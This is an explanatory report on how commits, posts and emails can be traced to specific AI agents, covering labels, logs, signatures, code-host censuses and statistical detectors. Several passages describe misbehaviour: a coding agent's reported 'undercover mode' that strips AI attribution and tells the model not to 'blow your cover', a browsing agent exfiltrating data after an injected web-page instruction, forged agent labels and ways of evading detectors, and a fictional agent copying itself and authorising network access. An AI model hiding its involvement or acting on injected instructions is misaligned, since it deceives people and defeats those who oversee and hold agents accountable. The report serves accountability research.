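# Attributing Commits, Posts and Emails to a Specific AI Agent

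## What it means to attribute an action to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and a control loop, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. People now let agents submit code, publish posts and send email, sometimes under accounts that belong to the agent and often under their own. In computer security, attribution has for decades mostly meant tracing an attack to a machine, a person or a government. Attributing a commit, post or email to an AI agent means establishing whether a particular agent produced it and whose agent that was.

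Suppose a volunteer who maintains a small date-parsing library receives a proposed change from a three-week-old account called mkade-dev. The change is a single commit, the unit in which the version-control system Git records changes, and it fixes a leap-year bug in eleven lines. The commit message is tidy, and the author field gives the name "M. Kade" and an email address. The maintainer can run the code to confirm that the fix works, but can't tell from the page whether M. Kade exists, whether a model wrote the code, or whether any person knew that the change was being submitted.

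### Five claims that come apart

"An agent did this" can mean at least five things:

1. Machine origin: software produced the content, not a person typing.
2. Model origin: a certain model or product produced it.
3. Deployment origin: it came from a certain deployment, meaning one running set-up of an agent with its own instructions, tools, accounts and memory, or from one session (a single run) of that deployment.
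4. Operator responsibility: a certain person or organisation, the operator, set up the deployment and could have changed or stopped it. Legal liability is a further question.
5. Autonomy: no person directed this particular act.

Suppose the account mkade-dev had sent near-identical fixes to forty repositories within six minutes. Nobody types that fast, so a program almost certainly sent them. But that doesn't establish that a language model was involved, because a simple script that swaps one function call for another would leave the same trail.

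Now suppose that M. Kade is a person who asked a chatbot for the fix, pasted the answer into an editor and committed it by hand. Model origin is true here, but deployment origin is false because no agent acted. Deployment origin can also be true when the operator is unknown. For example, an agent's blog might show one continuous memory across two hundred posts, including corrections of its own earlier mistakes. A reader who doesn't know who set up the agent could still reasonably conclude that a single deployment wrote all the posts.

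Identifying an agent's operator also doesn't establish that the agent acted autonomously. A company may acknowledge its agent's commit, but an employee may have typed "delete the failing test and commit". The instructions may also come from someone other than the operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent, deployed by its operator, that begins to send data out after reading an instruction a stranger injected into a web page.

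An investigator need not establish these claims in a fixed order. M. Kade's employer might confirm that the account belongs to the company but refuse to name the model. That would identify the operator and leave the model's origin unknown.

Published definitions involve different claims from this list. Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as determining the operator responsible for deploying the agent. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that investigators of a harmful act need to know which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted, which covers both deployment origin and operator responsibility. Researchers who count agent activity on code hosts mostly want to identify machine or model origin. Even when they succeed, they can't tell how autonomously the agent acted. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining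 Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that a commit by an agent may be fully autonomous or may include a developer's oversight and edits.

### What a commit, a signature and a log contain

According to Git's documentation, every commit contains an identifier for the complete set of files at that moment, the identifier of any parent commit, an author and a committer, each with a time, and a message. The author wrote the change and the committer recorded it, and the two differ when one person applies another's patch. Git computes the commit's ID as a cryptographic hash of these contents, which is a short string derived from them by a fixed formula. Any change to the contents gives a different string, and if the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly construct other data that gives the same one. If the maintainer writes down the ID of the leap-year commit, nobody can later alter its author or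 message unnoticed. The command that "amends" a commit makes a new one with a new ID.

But the hash protects a false statement as well as a true one. Whoever runs Git chooses the author and committer, and GitHub, the code host in the example, warns in *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* that this can make it hard for others to be confident who created a commit. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that the site looks up the commit's email address among those its users have registered and shows the matching user's profile next to the commit. The name and picture beside the eleven lines therefore show which address somebody entered in a configuration file. Whoever runs Git also chooses the commit message. Some agents end it with a trailer, a structured line such as Co-authored-by, that names the agent. Such a trailer is a label, meaning a statement of origin with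 nothing to prove it.

Someone who signs a commit has a pair of matched keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may hold. Software computes the signature from the private key and the exact bytes of the commit, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches those bytes. GitHub makes this check against, for example, a public key that the user has added to an account, and marks the commit "Verified" if it succeeds (GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes the procedure). A successful check shows that a holder of the private key signed those bytes, but not whether that holder was a person or an agent. An agent running on a developer's laptop with access to the developer's key makes signatures that outsiders cannot distinguish from the developer's own.

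A log is a list of dated entries that a system writes while it works. Git keeps a small one called the reflog, which records each movement of a branch. Git does not share the reflog with other copies of the repository, so a maintainer who downloads mkade-dev's branch gets the finished commit but not the reflog. For an agent, the most important log is the session log, which records the inputs, model outputs and tool calls of one run, with times. It can show things that a commit cannot, such as whether a person typed an instruction shortly before the act. But whoever keeps the log could edit it, and everyone else has to trust that they have not.

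### From operator to reader

Suppose mkade-dev is an agent. Its operator writes an instruction, say "find and fix small bugs in date libraries", and starts the runtime, the machine and software that run the control loop. The runtime sends the instruction and some files to the vendor, the company that hosts the model. The model's reply contains a command, which the runtime executes before adding the result to the text so far and calling the vendor again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as planning, acting and observing, and calls the software that turns the model's outputs into actions the harness. After perhaps thirty rounds, one command creates the commit and another pushes it to the platform, the service where the artifact appears and the maintainer reads it.

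At each point on this path a different slice of the event is visible.

| Point on the path | Visible there | Out of sight there |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The instruction, and the accounts and keys given to the agent | Individual acts, unless the operator approves each step or reads the session log |
| Agent runtime | Files read, commands run and their results, if the software keeps a session log | The vendor's and the platform's own records |
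| Vendor | The input and output of each model call, with its time, session identifier and account | The runtime, the tools, and the commit as it appears on the platform |
| Platform | The commit, the account that pushed it, and that account's logins and network addresses | The model calls and the vendor account behind them |
| Reader | The public commit and the account's public history | Nearly everything else |

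The vendor's row follows the system model of Chocron and colleagues, who assume that the vendor keeps such a log for a limited time. The log may well contain the text of a commit command, because the model wrote that text. Whatever the runtime sends back is the vendor's only evidence of what the operator's machine then did with the command.

Chocron and colleagues call the result an observability gap, because the affected party sees only the act and the vendor sees only the account. Their main example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in an evaluation it was running. The attack was attributed only when the two investigations were connected. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify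 OpenAI as the vendor to contact.

Investigators can still trace an action to an operator by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal orders. Chocron and colleagues do not dispute this, but they argue that the process cannot keep up with agents acting at machine speed, because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. They propose a shortcut in which an authorised party plants distinctive content for the agent to read and the vendor searches its logs for that content.

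Joining the two halves identifies only a session and an account, which falls short of their definition of attribution. The person using the account's key may have stolen it. The account may also belong to a firm that resells model access to thousands of customers, in which case the search has to start again with that firm's records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that some services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous internet user, not to a legal entity. If the operator runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, there is no vendor log.

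### Why agents make an old problem harder

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a paper about hacking by humans, distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the specific person pressing the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. Agents use many of the same accounts and networks as people and leave many of the same traces, so Chocron and colleagues argue that agents are not inherently more anonymous. But when an agent acts, there is often no person pressing the keys. Participants in an Institute for Security and Technology workshop, reported in *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), observed that current authentication and logging practices are based on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each online action.

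Copying makes it harder to attribute an action to a particular agent. Chan and colleagues define an agent instance as a model and its supporting software running for a particular user, with its own interaction history, tools and memory. Thousands of instances can share one model but serve different users and behave differently, so even strong evidence identifying the model fits all of them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a fictional example. A household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a wifi connection, the copies consult models from other companies, and at some point an agent authorises the use of a defence contractor's network. The record contains the agent's description of itself, "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but nobody claims the agent. Even if accurate, the name identifies a product, not a user. By the time anyone investigates,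 some of the other agents involved have not existed for months. Investigators therefore cannot even tie the act to a human principal, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity.

A deployment's model can also change while everything else stays the same. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the crew replaces one by one. For attribution, the practical consequences matter more than the philosophical puzzle. If M. Kade's agent keeps its instructions, accounts and memory but moves to another vendor's model, it is still the same deployment in the sense used here. However, a statistical fingerprint of the old model no longer matches it, and the old vendor's logs stop on the day of the move.

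A single project can mix many models. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote a machine-checked proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory. The project's usage records list eighteen named models from several vendors, plus some usage with no model recorded. In a follow-up run, orchestrating sessions on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra delegated parts of the task to other agents, called sub-agents, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If a sub-agent on Claude writes a commit because a session on Astra told it to, the commit could defensibly be attributed to either model, and neither vendor's log may contain the whole exchange.

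The same project gives an unusually accurate measure of how often agents commit under human accounts, because the team already knew that language-model sessions had generated all 2,778 commits in its history. In the metadata, Lu and colleagues found 464 commits under agent-named accounts and another 324 under human accounts with a trailer naming an agent, together 28.4% of the total. The remaining 1,990 commits name a human author and carry no mark of an agent, so an outsider relying on the metadata would have credited people with almost three quarters of the commits. Nobody intended to hide the agents' role. Early in the project, the agents ran in terminals on the developers' own machines and committed under the default Git credentials there. The team configured separate identities and trailers only later.

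GitHub's records also list 782 inline replies in review threads under ordinary user accounts, although agents running on developers' credentials posted all of them. People still supervised the project: they set its milestones and decided what to do when the proof and the published paper disagreed. Agents made every commit, but the author field and the trailer don't show which commits followed from a person's decision that day and which came from an agent working through its task list.

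## Labels that agents and their users attach

If mkade-dev's leap-year commit message had ended with "Co-authored-by: Claude", the maintainer would probably have stopped wondering who wrote it. Labels like this are the first evidence most readers see, and almost every published count of agent activity depends on them. But anyone who can write a commit can also add, delete or fake a label.

### Labels in use

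GitHub's Copilot agent, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests (requests that a project accept a set of commits) from their own bot accounts. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and, in most cases, Cursor open them from the developer's account, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). A bot account is easy to notice, but it identifies only the product. All of Devin's customers share the account devin-ai-integration[bot], so a maintainer can't tell from the name which customer was using Devin.

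Agents that use a developer's account can still leave identifying text. Claude Code ends its commit messages with a "Generated with Claude Code" line and a trailer that names Claude as co-author. Replit, a service for building apps, writes "Generated by Replit". Aider, an open-source terminal tool, adds "(aider)" to the author's name, as in "M. Kade (aider)". The branch name may also begin with the agent's name. Many projects keep configuration files such as CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules, which hold instructions the agent reads when it starts work. These files label the project as a whole rather than any one commit.

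Email has looser conventions. The From line contains an address and a display name. The user chooses the display name, so an agent's email can appear under "Kade Assistant (AI)" or "M. Kade". The internet standard RFC 3834 defines a header, Auto-Submitted, that a program can use to mark a message as automatic. Its usual values distinguish automatic mail from mail that a person sent, but don't identify the program or its operator.

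On social networks, the account's owner usually turns on the automation label. On Mastodon, ticking a box adds an "automated" badge to the profile. X has a similar label that also shows the handle of the account managing the bot, so it is one of the few labels that point towards an operator, though the managing account may be pseudonymous.

### A census of 180 million repositories

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million Git repositories for traces of agents. They compared the December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots of World of Code, a research archive of public repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and smaller hosts. In their June 2026 census, they sorted the traces into four types. They then checked a random sample of each type by hand, 495 hits in total, to estimate precision, the share of hits that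 are correct.

| Type of trace | Example | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The single identity under which the agent OpenHands commits | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file only | copilot-instructions.md | No check | 92.0% |

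Several of the errors came from words with other uses. Claude is also a first name, and one search for it as a display name turned up people called Claude. None of the eight hits sampled from the 2025 snapshot was correct, and four of the eight from the 2026 snapshot were. A broad search for "codex" matched commits about unrelated repositories and data fields. Searches also fail when the researcher doesn't know the exact wording a vendor uses. The first pattern for Replit found four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, one of them genuine. After Khosravani and Mockus added a second trailer that Replit writes, the pattern found 312,705.

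Hand-checking can distinguish Claude the agent from a person named Claude, but it can't detect a forged label. The checkers saw the project's address and the commit message, so a well-copied trailer would have passed. The same caution applies to Hora and Robbes (2026), who inspected 500 commits that their search had attributed to agents and judged all 500 correct in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*. These precision figures show how reliably a search finds labels that look real, but those labels could still be false.

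The number of commits attributed to Claude Code can vary thirtyfold depending on the search method. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits whose author field contains the address of Anthropic's bot account. Adding commits whose message contains Claude's trailer or its "generated with" line brought the total to 850,157. Only 21,971 commits appeared in both searches. Claude Code usually commits under the developer's name, and in those commits only the message mentions the agent. In the April 2026 snapshot, the account search found a similarly small share, 4.0% of 886,122 commits.

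Khosravani and Mockus treat 850,157 as a lower bound on the number of Claude Code commits, because they cannot count those without any label. In the mathematical project that Lu and colleagues described, little more than a quarter of the agents' commits had labels, though one project is a poor basis for estimating the share in millions of others.

A trailer also doesn't show how much the agent did. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 commits that their message search had correctly flagged. They judged that a person had written 7 of them, with an agent credited as co-author, and that the agent had written the rest. They advise treating a match as "agent-touched", not as proof that the agent worked alone.

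Configuration files reveal users whom commit searches miss, but they are weaker evidence than labelled commits. In December 2024, Copilot's instruction file appeared in 92,276 projects, while Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Claude's files appeared in 21,078 projects in April 2026, and 13,407 of those projects (63.6%) also had at least one commit labelled as Claude's. In a smaller sample, Hora and Robbes similarly found that only 1,219 of 2,168 repositories with files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor contained commits with an agent's label. In the remaining repositories, the agents may have worked without labels, or somebody may have added the file and never used the agent. Some files also don't identify a product. The census counts AGENTS.md under Codex, for example, but agents from several vendors read it.

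### Why pull requests and commits show different agents

AIDev, a dataset by Li, Zhang and Hassan, lists 932,791 pull requests that five agents made between December 2024 and July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus compare these figures with their own commit counts from the October 2025 snapshot.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
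| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for nearly all the work in the left column and very little in the right. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this mainly to how each agent delivers its work. Codex and Cursor run as cloud services and submit pull requests. A maintainer who accepts a pull request can "squash" it, replacing all its commits with a single new one, which can remove the name of any agent credited in the old commits. Claude Code commits directly, often without a pull request.

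The two methods also find different projects. For the months that AIDev covers, the commit search found 7,102 repositories using Claude Code and AIDev found 1,915. A pull-request count misses 79% of the repositories that the commit search identifies. The commit search found 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories. Devin, which both commits directly and opens pull requests, is the exception, with 3,657 repositories in both datasets.

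But part of the gap comes from how the searches were done. The census has no Cursor commits because Khosravani and Mockus searched for a name suffix that Cursor did not use. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for the author account cursoragent instead and found 1,160 Cursor commits in only 1,226 repositories. The study left out Codex because none of its rules could identify Codex commits. A zero in the right-hand column therefore means that the census found no matching label, and the agent may still have written much of the code.

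The kind of work an agent appears to do depends on whether its pull requests or its direct commits are sampled. Khosravani and Mockus applied the same classification to both for Devin, using only those whose titles or messages follow a common naming convention. New features made up 45% of the pull requests and 21% of the commits, while bug fixes made up 27% and 46%. The two samples don't come from matched repositories.

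### Agents counted as people

AIDev also contains a sample of 6,618 pull requests by humans, which researchers use for comparison. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) searched this sample for marks that only AI tools leave, such as a trailer naming a tool or a link to an agent's session, and found them in 334 pull requests (5.0%). This count is cautious because it excludes ordinary Co-authored-by and Signed-off-by trailers, which people also write for each other. Including them would have roughly tripled the figure.

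Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, cleaned the same sample more aggressively. They searched usernames for "[bot]" and the text of the pull requests for names such as Copilot and Claude, then checked the matches by hand. They removed 1,044 entries, almost 16% of the sample. Their figure includes ordinary bots as well as AI agents, which explains at least some of the difference.

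Both teams could find only agents that had left a label. AIDev's agent group has the same problem, most of all with Claude Code. Ghaleb notes that AIDev identifies Copilot and Devin by their bot accounts, whatever the pull request contains, but Claude Code only by the trailer it appends. All 458 Claude Code pull requests in Ghaleb's cleaned version of the dataset have that trailer. If a developer had deleted it, the pull request would have been left out of the agent group and could have ended up in the human group. Researchers need statistical classifiers, which guess from style, to look for such cases.

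More recent studies define their groups more carefully. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* calls its comparison group "human" for brevity, but states that the group strictly contains pull requests without detected agent markers, and excludes pull requests that fit neither group. Horikawa and colleagues define human commits the same way. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 336,041 merged Java pull requests by branch name, tags and author, and checks the commits' authors and co-authors only if those reveal nothing. It ignores the list of people assigned to the pull request, since a developer may assign Copilot only to review the code. It classifies 115,771 pull requests as agent-supported and 215,388 as human-authored, and attributes the rest to bots and to agents outside the study. The human group is again whatever remained after the search, so it includes any unlabeled agent work.

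### Missing labels

Vendors let users decide whether a label appears. Claude Code's settings let a user replace the commit attribution with any other text, and both users and administrators can switch off Cursor's trailer, as Horikawa and colleagues report. According to Ghaleb, removing a trailer takes one configuration line.

Labels also depend on default settings, which many people never change. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, can add Copilot to a commit as co-author, and Horikawa and colleagues note that the default for this setting changed in three consecutive releases. A developer who kept the same habits could have produced labelled commits one month and unlabelled ones the next. A researcher who plotted the labels over time would see an apparent rise or fall in Copilot use when only the default had changed.

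A vendor can also build the removal into the agent. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that developers found code in it that removes Anthropic-specific names, including "Claude Code", when the tool works in public repositories. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) calls the feature "undercover mode" and quotes its instruction to the model, "Do not blow your cover." It reports that the mode keeps both AI attributions and internal model names out of public Git histories.

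Accounts of the mode's purpose differ. The security company Trend Micro describes it as a safeguard that stops the agent from revealing model codenames and other internal information when Anthropic's staff contribute to public repositories. The newsletter article *Inside Claude Code* suggests it may let Anthropic test unannounced models without disclosing them. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, wrote that hiding codenames was reasonable but that having the AI "actively pretend to be human" was not. Anthropic explained only the leak, which it blamed on a packaging issue caused by human error in statements to VentureBeat and to Axios for *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). It did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment.

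If the mode runs only for Anthropic's staff, as Trend Micro's description implies, it probably hides a small fraction of all Claude Code commits. But it removes the only label AIDev uses to recognise Claude Code, and an outsider can't tell from the commit that anything is missing. Other organisations could write similar instructions for their own agents, and VentureBeat expects corporate customers to want them.

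Without a label, a dispute over whether AI wrote a contribution can go unresolved. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, which more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor replied that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. None of the commits named an agent, so a dataset that counts unlabelled commits as human would count these as human too, but Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the evidence is inconclusive.

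### False labels

Forging a label takes no more skill than deleting one. Git doesn't check the author field, so M. Kade could write a commit by hand, enter the email address that GitHub associates with Copilot, and have Copilot's name appear beside the code. Forging a Co-authored-by line is even easier, because it is ordinary text in the commit message. Copilot's cloud agent signs its commits, so a careful reader could notice that a forged one lacks the signature, but a Co-authored-by line naming Claude or Cursor has no comparable mark to check.

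An employee who broke a release might name an agent as the commit's author to avoid blame. An attacker may want a malicious change to look like routine automation so that reviewers approve it without much scrutiny. The security firm Checkmarx reported that in July 2023 attackers used stolen access tokens to push malicious commits into hundreds of GitHub repositories, with Dependabot entered as the author. Dependabot is GitHub's tool for updating a project's software libraries, and maintainers see its name so often that many stop reading what it submits. It isn't a language-model agent, but an attacker could use an agent's name in the same way. Any search that identifies commits by author name would count the attackers' code as Dependabot's.

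Attackers have also used agents' names to disguise malicious downloads. Trend Micro's timeline of one campaign lists files called ClaudeCode_x64, offered through GitHub's release pages, that carried Vidar, a program that steals passwords and other data. The files were aimed at people who wanted to install the agent. The attack shows how much trust a product name can attract, though it didn't involve passing off a commit as an agent's work.

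Some contradictory labels probably have innocent causes. *Testing with Coding Agents* found 373 pull requests that matched two or more agents, and Horikawa and colleagues discarded 243 commits for the same reason. A developer may switch tools halfway through a task, or one agent may rewrite another's commit and keep the old trailer. Every name may then be accurate, but the reader still can't tell which agent wrote a particular line.

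### Rules that demand a label

Open-source projects have begun to publish rules for crediting AI tools. The Linux kernel's documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to credit an AI tool with an Assisted-by trailer that gives the agent's name and the model version. It forbids agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because that line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and only humans may certify this. The person who submits the patch must review the generated code, take responsibility for it and add their own Signed-off-by line.

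Fedora, a Linux distribution, adopted a policy in 2025 that permits AI-assisted contributions and requires disclosure when a significant part of the work is unchanged AI output. In 2024, Gentoo, another distribution, banned contributions made with AI tools. A ban relies most on contributors' honesty, because a truthful label gets the contribution rejected. Ghaleb points out that maintainers can't reliably enforce disclosure rules or tool restrictions when they can't tell whether an agent is behind the submitting account. These policies still give maintainers grounds to reject work or exclude a contributor once they discover a violation.

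In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act makes some labelling a legal duty. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period to 2 December 2026 for the machine-readable marking of output from systems that were already on the market. The article contains three duties that bear on agents:

- A provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system, must design a system that interacts directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
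- A provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form as artificially generated. There is an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in.
- A deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally, must disclose that text is AI-generated if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty lapses if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

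An agent that emails strangers or replies to them on a social network may well fall under the duty to inform people. It is less clear whether the article covers commits, since it mentions synthetic text but not source code, and a maintainer reading a pull request may or may not be "interacting" with the agent behind it. Under the exception for reviewed text, a post written entirely by a model can also lawfully appear without any notice.

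Even full compliance would leave most attribution questions open. Article 50 requires a statement that AI was involved, but not the name of the model, the deployment or the operator. The two trailers in the kernel's policy together identify a model and a responsible person, which may be enough for a maintainer who wants somebody to answer for a bug. But if the same person runs two agents on the same model, one to fix drivers and another to tidy documentation, the two agents' patches carry identical labels.

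Khosravani and Mockus call for a standard format for AI attribution in Git commits, and Horikawa and colleagues urge developers of agents to record attribution when the commit is made. A common format would remove much of the guesswork about wording that invalidated the census's first Replit count. It could also include an identifier for the deployment. The maintainer of the date library could then see which of M. Kade's agents was credited with the leap-year fix, but would still have to trust whoever wrote the commit message.

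## Statistical detection of agent-written commits and text

If mkade-dev's commit has no label, the maintainer can still examine its contents. The message may be longer than most people write, or the description may have headings and bullet points typical of one product. A pattern that is more common for one source than for others is called a fingerprint. Researchers look for fingerprints with classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples of known origin. Two studies from 2026 applied classifiers to code contributions, with results that look contradictory. In one study, the classifier identified the right agent almost every time, but in the other, two out of three flags were wrong.

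### Telling five agents apart

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,580 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all submitted by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code. Ghaleb measured 53 features of each pull request, including the length of its commit messages, the number of bullet points in its description and the hour of submission, then dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. Ghaleb used the remaining 41 to train an XGBoost model to predict the agent. XGBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Ghaleb trained the model on four fifths of the pull requests, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every pull request had been tested.

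| Agent | Pull requests | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 99% | 99% | 0.99 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 99% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 93% | 96% | 0.94 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 88% | 83% | 0.85 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 82% | 57% | 0.67 |

F1 combines precision and recall (the share of true cases found) into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

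F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Ghaleb's reported 97.2% is a weighted F1, an average in which each agent counts in proportion to its pull requests. Codex supplies 65% of them and Claude Code 1.4%, so missing every Claude Code pull request would have lowered the figure by only about one point. The unweighted average of the five agents' F1 scores is 89%. The classifier mislabeled 137 Claude Code pull requests as Devin's, which accounts for most of those it missed.

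The share of multi-line commit messages contributed most to the predictions. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb found that Codex's messages are very short, with a median of 35 characters, and reversed an earlier interpretation that they are unusually detailed. The feature can still separate Codex from the other agents because Codex scores low on it. Many of the other agents' messages had several lines only because they included a trailer. Once Ghaleb deleted the trailers, the share of multi-line messages dropped from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot, so the original classifier had relied partly on trailers that labeled the agent.

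*AgenTag* therefore removes trailers, session links, vendors' templates and tool names before measuring anything. The new classifier reached a weighted F1 of 0.947 on the remaining text, against 0.973 with everything left in. Codex's F1 fell only slightly, but Claude Code's fell from 0.72 to 0.45. AIDev identifies Claude Code by its trailer, so 0.45 is the fairer estimate of how well its habits alone identify it.

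Almost all of the remaining fingerprint is in the prose. A classifier using titles, descriptions and commit messages reached an F1 of 0.89 on a sample more evenly balanced across agents, while one using only code reached 0.59. For example, Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Studies of human programmers have instead found that code style identifies them best. The eleven-line leap-year fix is probably the least useful part of M. Kade's pull request for identifying the agent that wrote it.

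### Finding agents among people

Ghaleb's classifier could choose only among five agents, but a maintainer who receives the leap-year fix also needs "a person" as a possible answer. *AgenTag* includes a separate test on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, in which the classifier reached an F1 of 0.89. It reached 0.81 when it used only the pull request's text and was tested on repositories absent from its training data.

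AIDev's human group is known to contain some AI-assisted work, so Ghaleb used it to check the classifier's scores. The classifier, which had no access to labels, rated 87 of the 6,618 supposedly human pull requests as more than 90% likely to be an agent's. Of those 87, 39% carried an explicit mark of an AI tool, compared with 5% of the whole group, so at least the highest scores track real use of agents.

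Agents make fewer than half of the commits in an ordinary repository, however. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories, covering a period before AI assistants, a period with assistants but few agents, and the months from June 2025 to August 2026. They identified five agents by their accounts and trailers, with Google's Jules in place of Codex, and filtered out known bots. Then they masked the labels, trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. The main test used 2,704,768 commits from the most recent period, and agents had made 5.9% of them.

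The best detector in the main test scored commits by the words in their messages and code, and reached an AUC of 0.859. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A maintainer has to pick a single threshold for flagging commits. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, warns that a detector can have a respectable AUC and still find almost nothing when users require a low false-positive rate. Horikawa and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on separate validation data, and their detector then found 49.7% of the agents' commits with a precision of 33.2%.

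### What a flag is worth

Applied to 10,000 commits, those rates give roughly the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |

The detector wrongly flags about 6% of the human commits. Because human commits outnumber agent commits sixteen to one, two-thirds of the commits it flags are human.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before the test, the odds that a commit came from an agent are 0.059/0.941, or about 1 to 16. After a flag, they are 0.332/0.668, or about 1 to 2. The flag multiplies the odds by about 8, which is the recall divided by the false-positive rate. This multiplier doesn't depend on how common agents are, provided the detector's recall and false-positive rate don't change. A flag would be right about 89% of the time in a project where agents make half of the commits, and about 7%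 of the time where they make 1%.

A maintainer who has other evidence about M. Kade, such as the forty near-identical fixes sent within six minutes, can start from a higher-than-average probability that an agent wrote the commit. Running a second detector on the same commit message adds much less, because both scores probably depend on the same long sentences. A stricter threshold doesn't help much either. When Horikawa and colleagues kept only the top 1% of scores from their XGBoost detector, its precision was only 31.6%, and it found one in twenty agent commits.

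Most of the apparent conflict with Ghaleb comes from the choice of measure. The detector with 33.2% precision has a weighted F1 of 0.919 because human commits dominate the average and the detector is usually right about them. On a balanced sample, Horikawa and colleagues obtained a weighted F1 of at most 0.780, close to the 0.769 they cite from *AgenTag* for commit messages. The two teams therefore roughly agree where they measure the same thing. Naming one of five agents is also easier than finding agents among people, and a pull request usually contains more prose than a single commit.

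The 33.2% figure is uncertain. "Human" means only that no label was found, so some of the 590 false alarms may be unlabelled agent work, and the true precision could be higher. But the detectors were trained on agent commits that still had their labels. Someone who deletes a trailer may well rewrite the message too, which would make the commit harder to detect. Horikawa and colleagues say the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

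### Message length, new agents and changing habits

These detectors rely heavily on length. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human message has 10. A detector that used only the number of words, changed lines and changed files reached an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the 0.792 of an XGBoost model with 32 features. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the XGBoost model's AUC fell to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and the word-based detector's fell to 0.600. A person who writes long, careful messages is therefore likely to be mistaken for Claude Code, and an agent told to keep its messages under ten words would be much harder to detect.

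OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a much more capable model, did only about as well as the trained detectors, with an AUC of 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits after seeing sixteen labelled examples. A short message and a routine code change may not contain much evidence of whether an agent wrote them. People's own messages have also grown longer since AI assistants arrived, which further narrows the gap between human and agent messages.

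Detectors do even worse on agents missing from their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues excluded Claude Code and every repository where it appeared from training, the word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code dropped to 0.524. XGBoost still had an AUC of 0.702, but with the threshold chosen on the other agents, it caught about 700 of Claude Code's 141,034 commits (0.5%). *AgenTag* reports an AUC of 0.84 for unseen agents, but that figure measures how well the system distinguishes a new agent from four familiar ones, not from a person.

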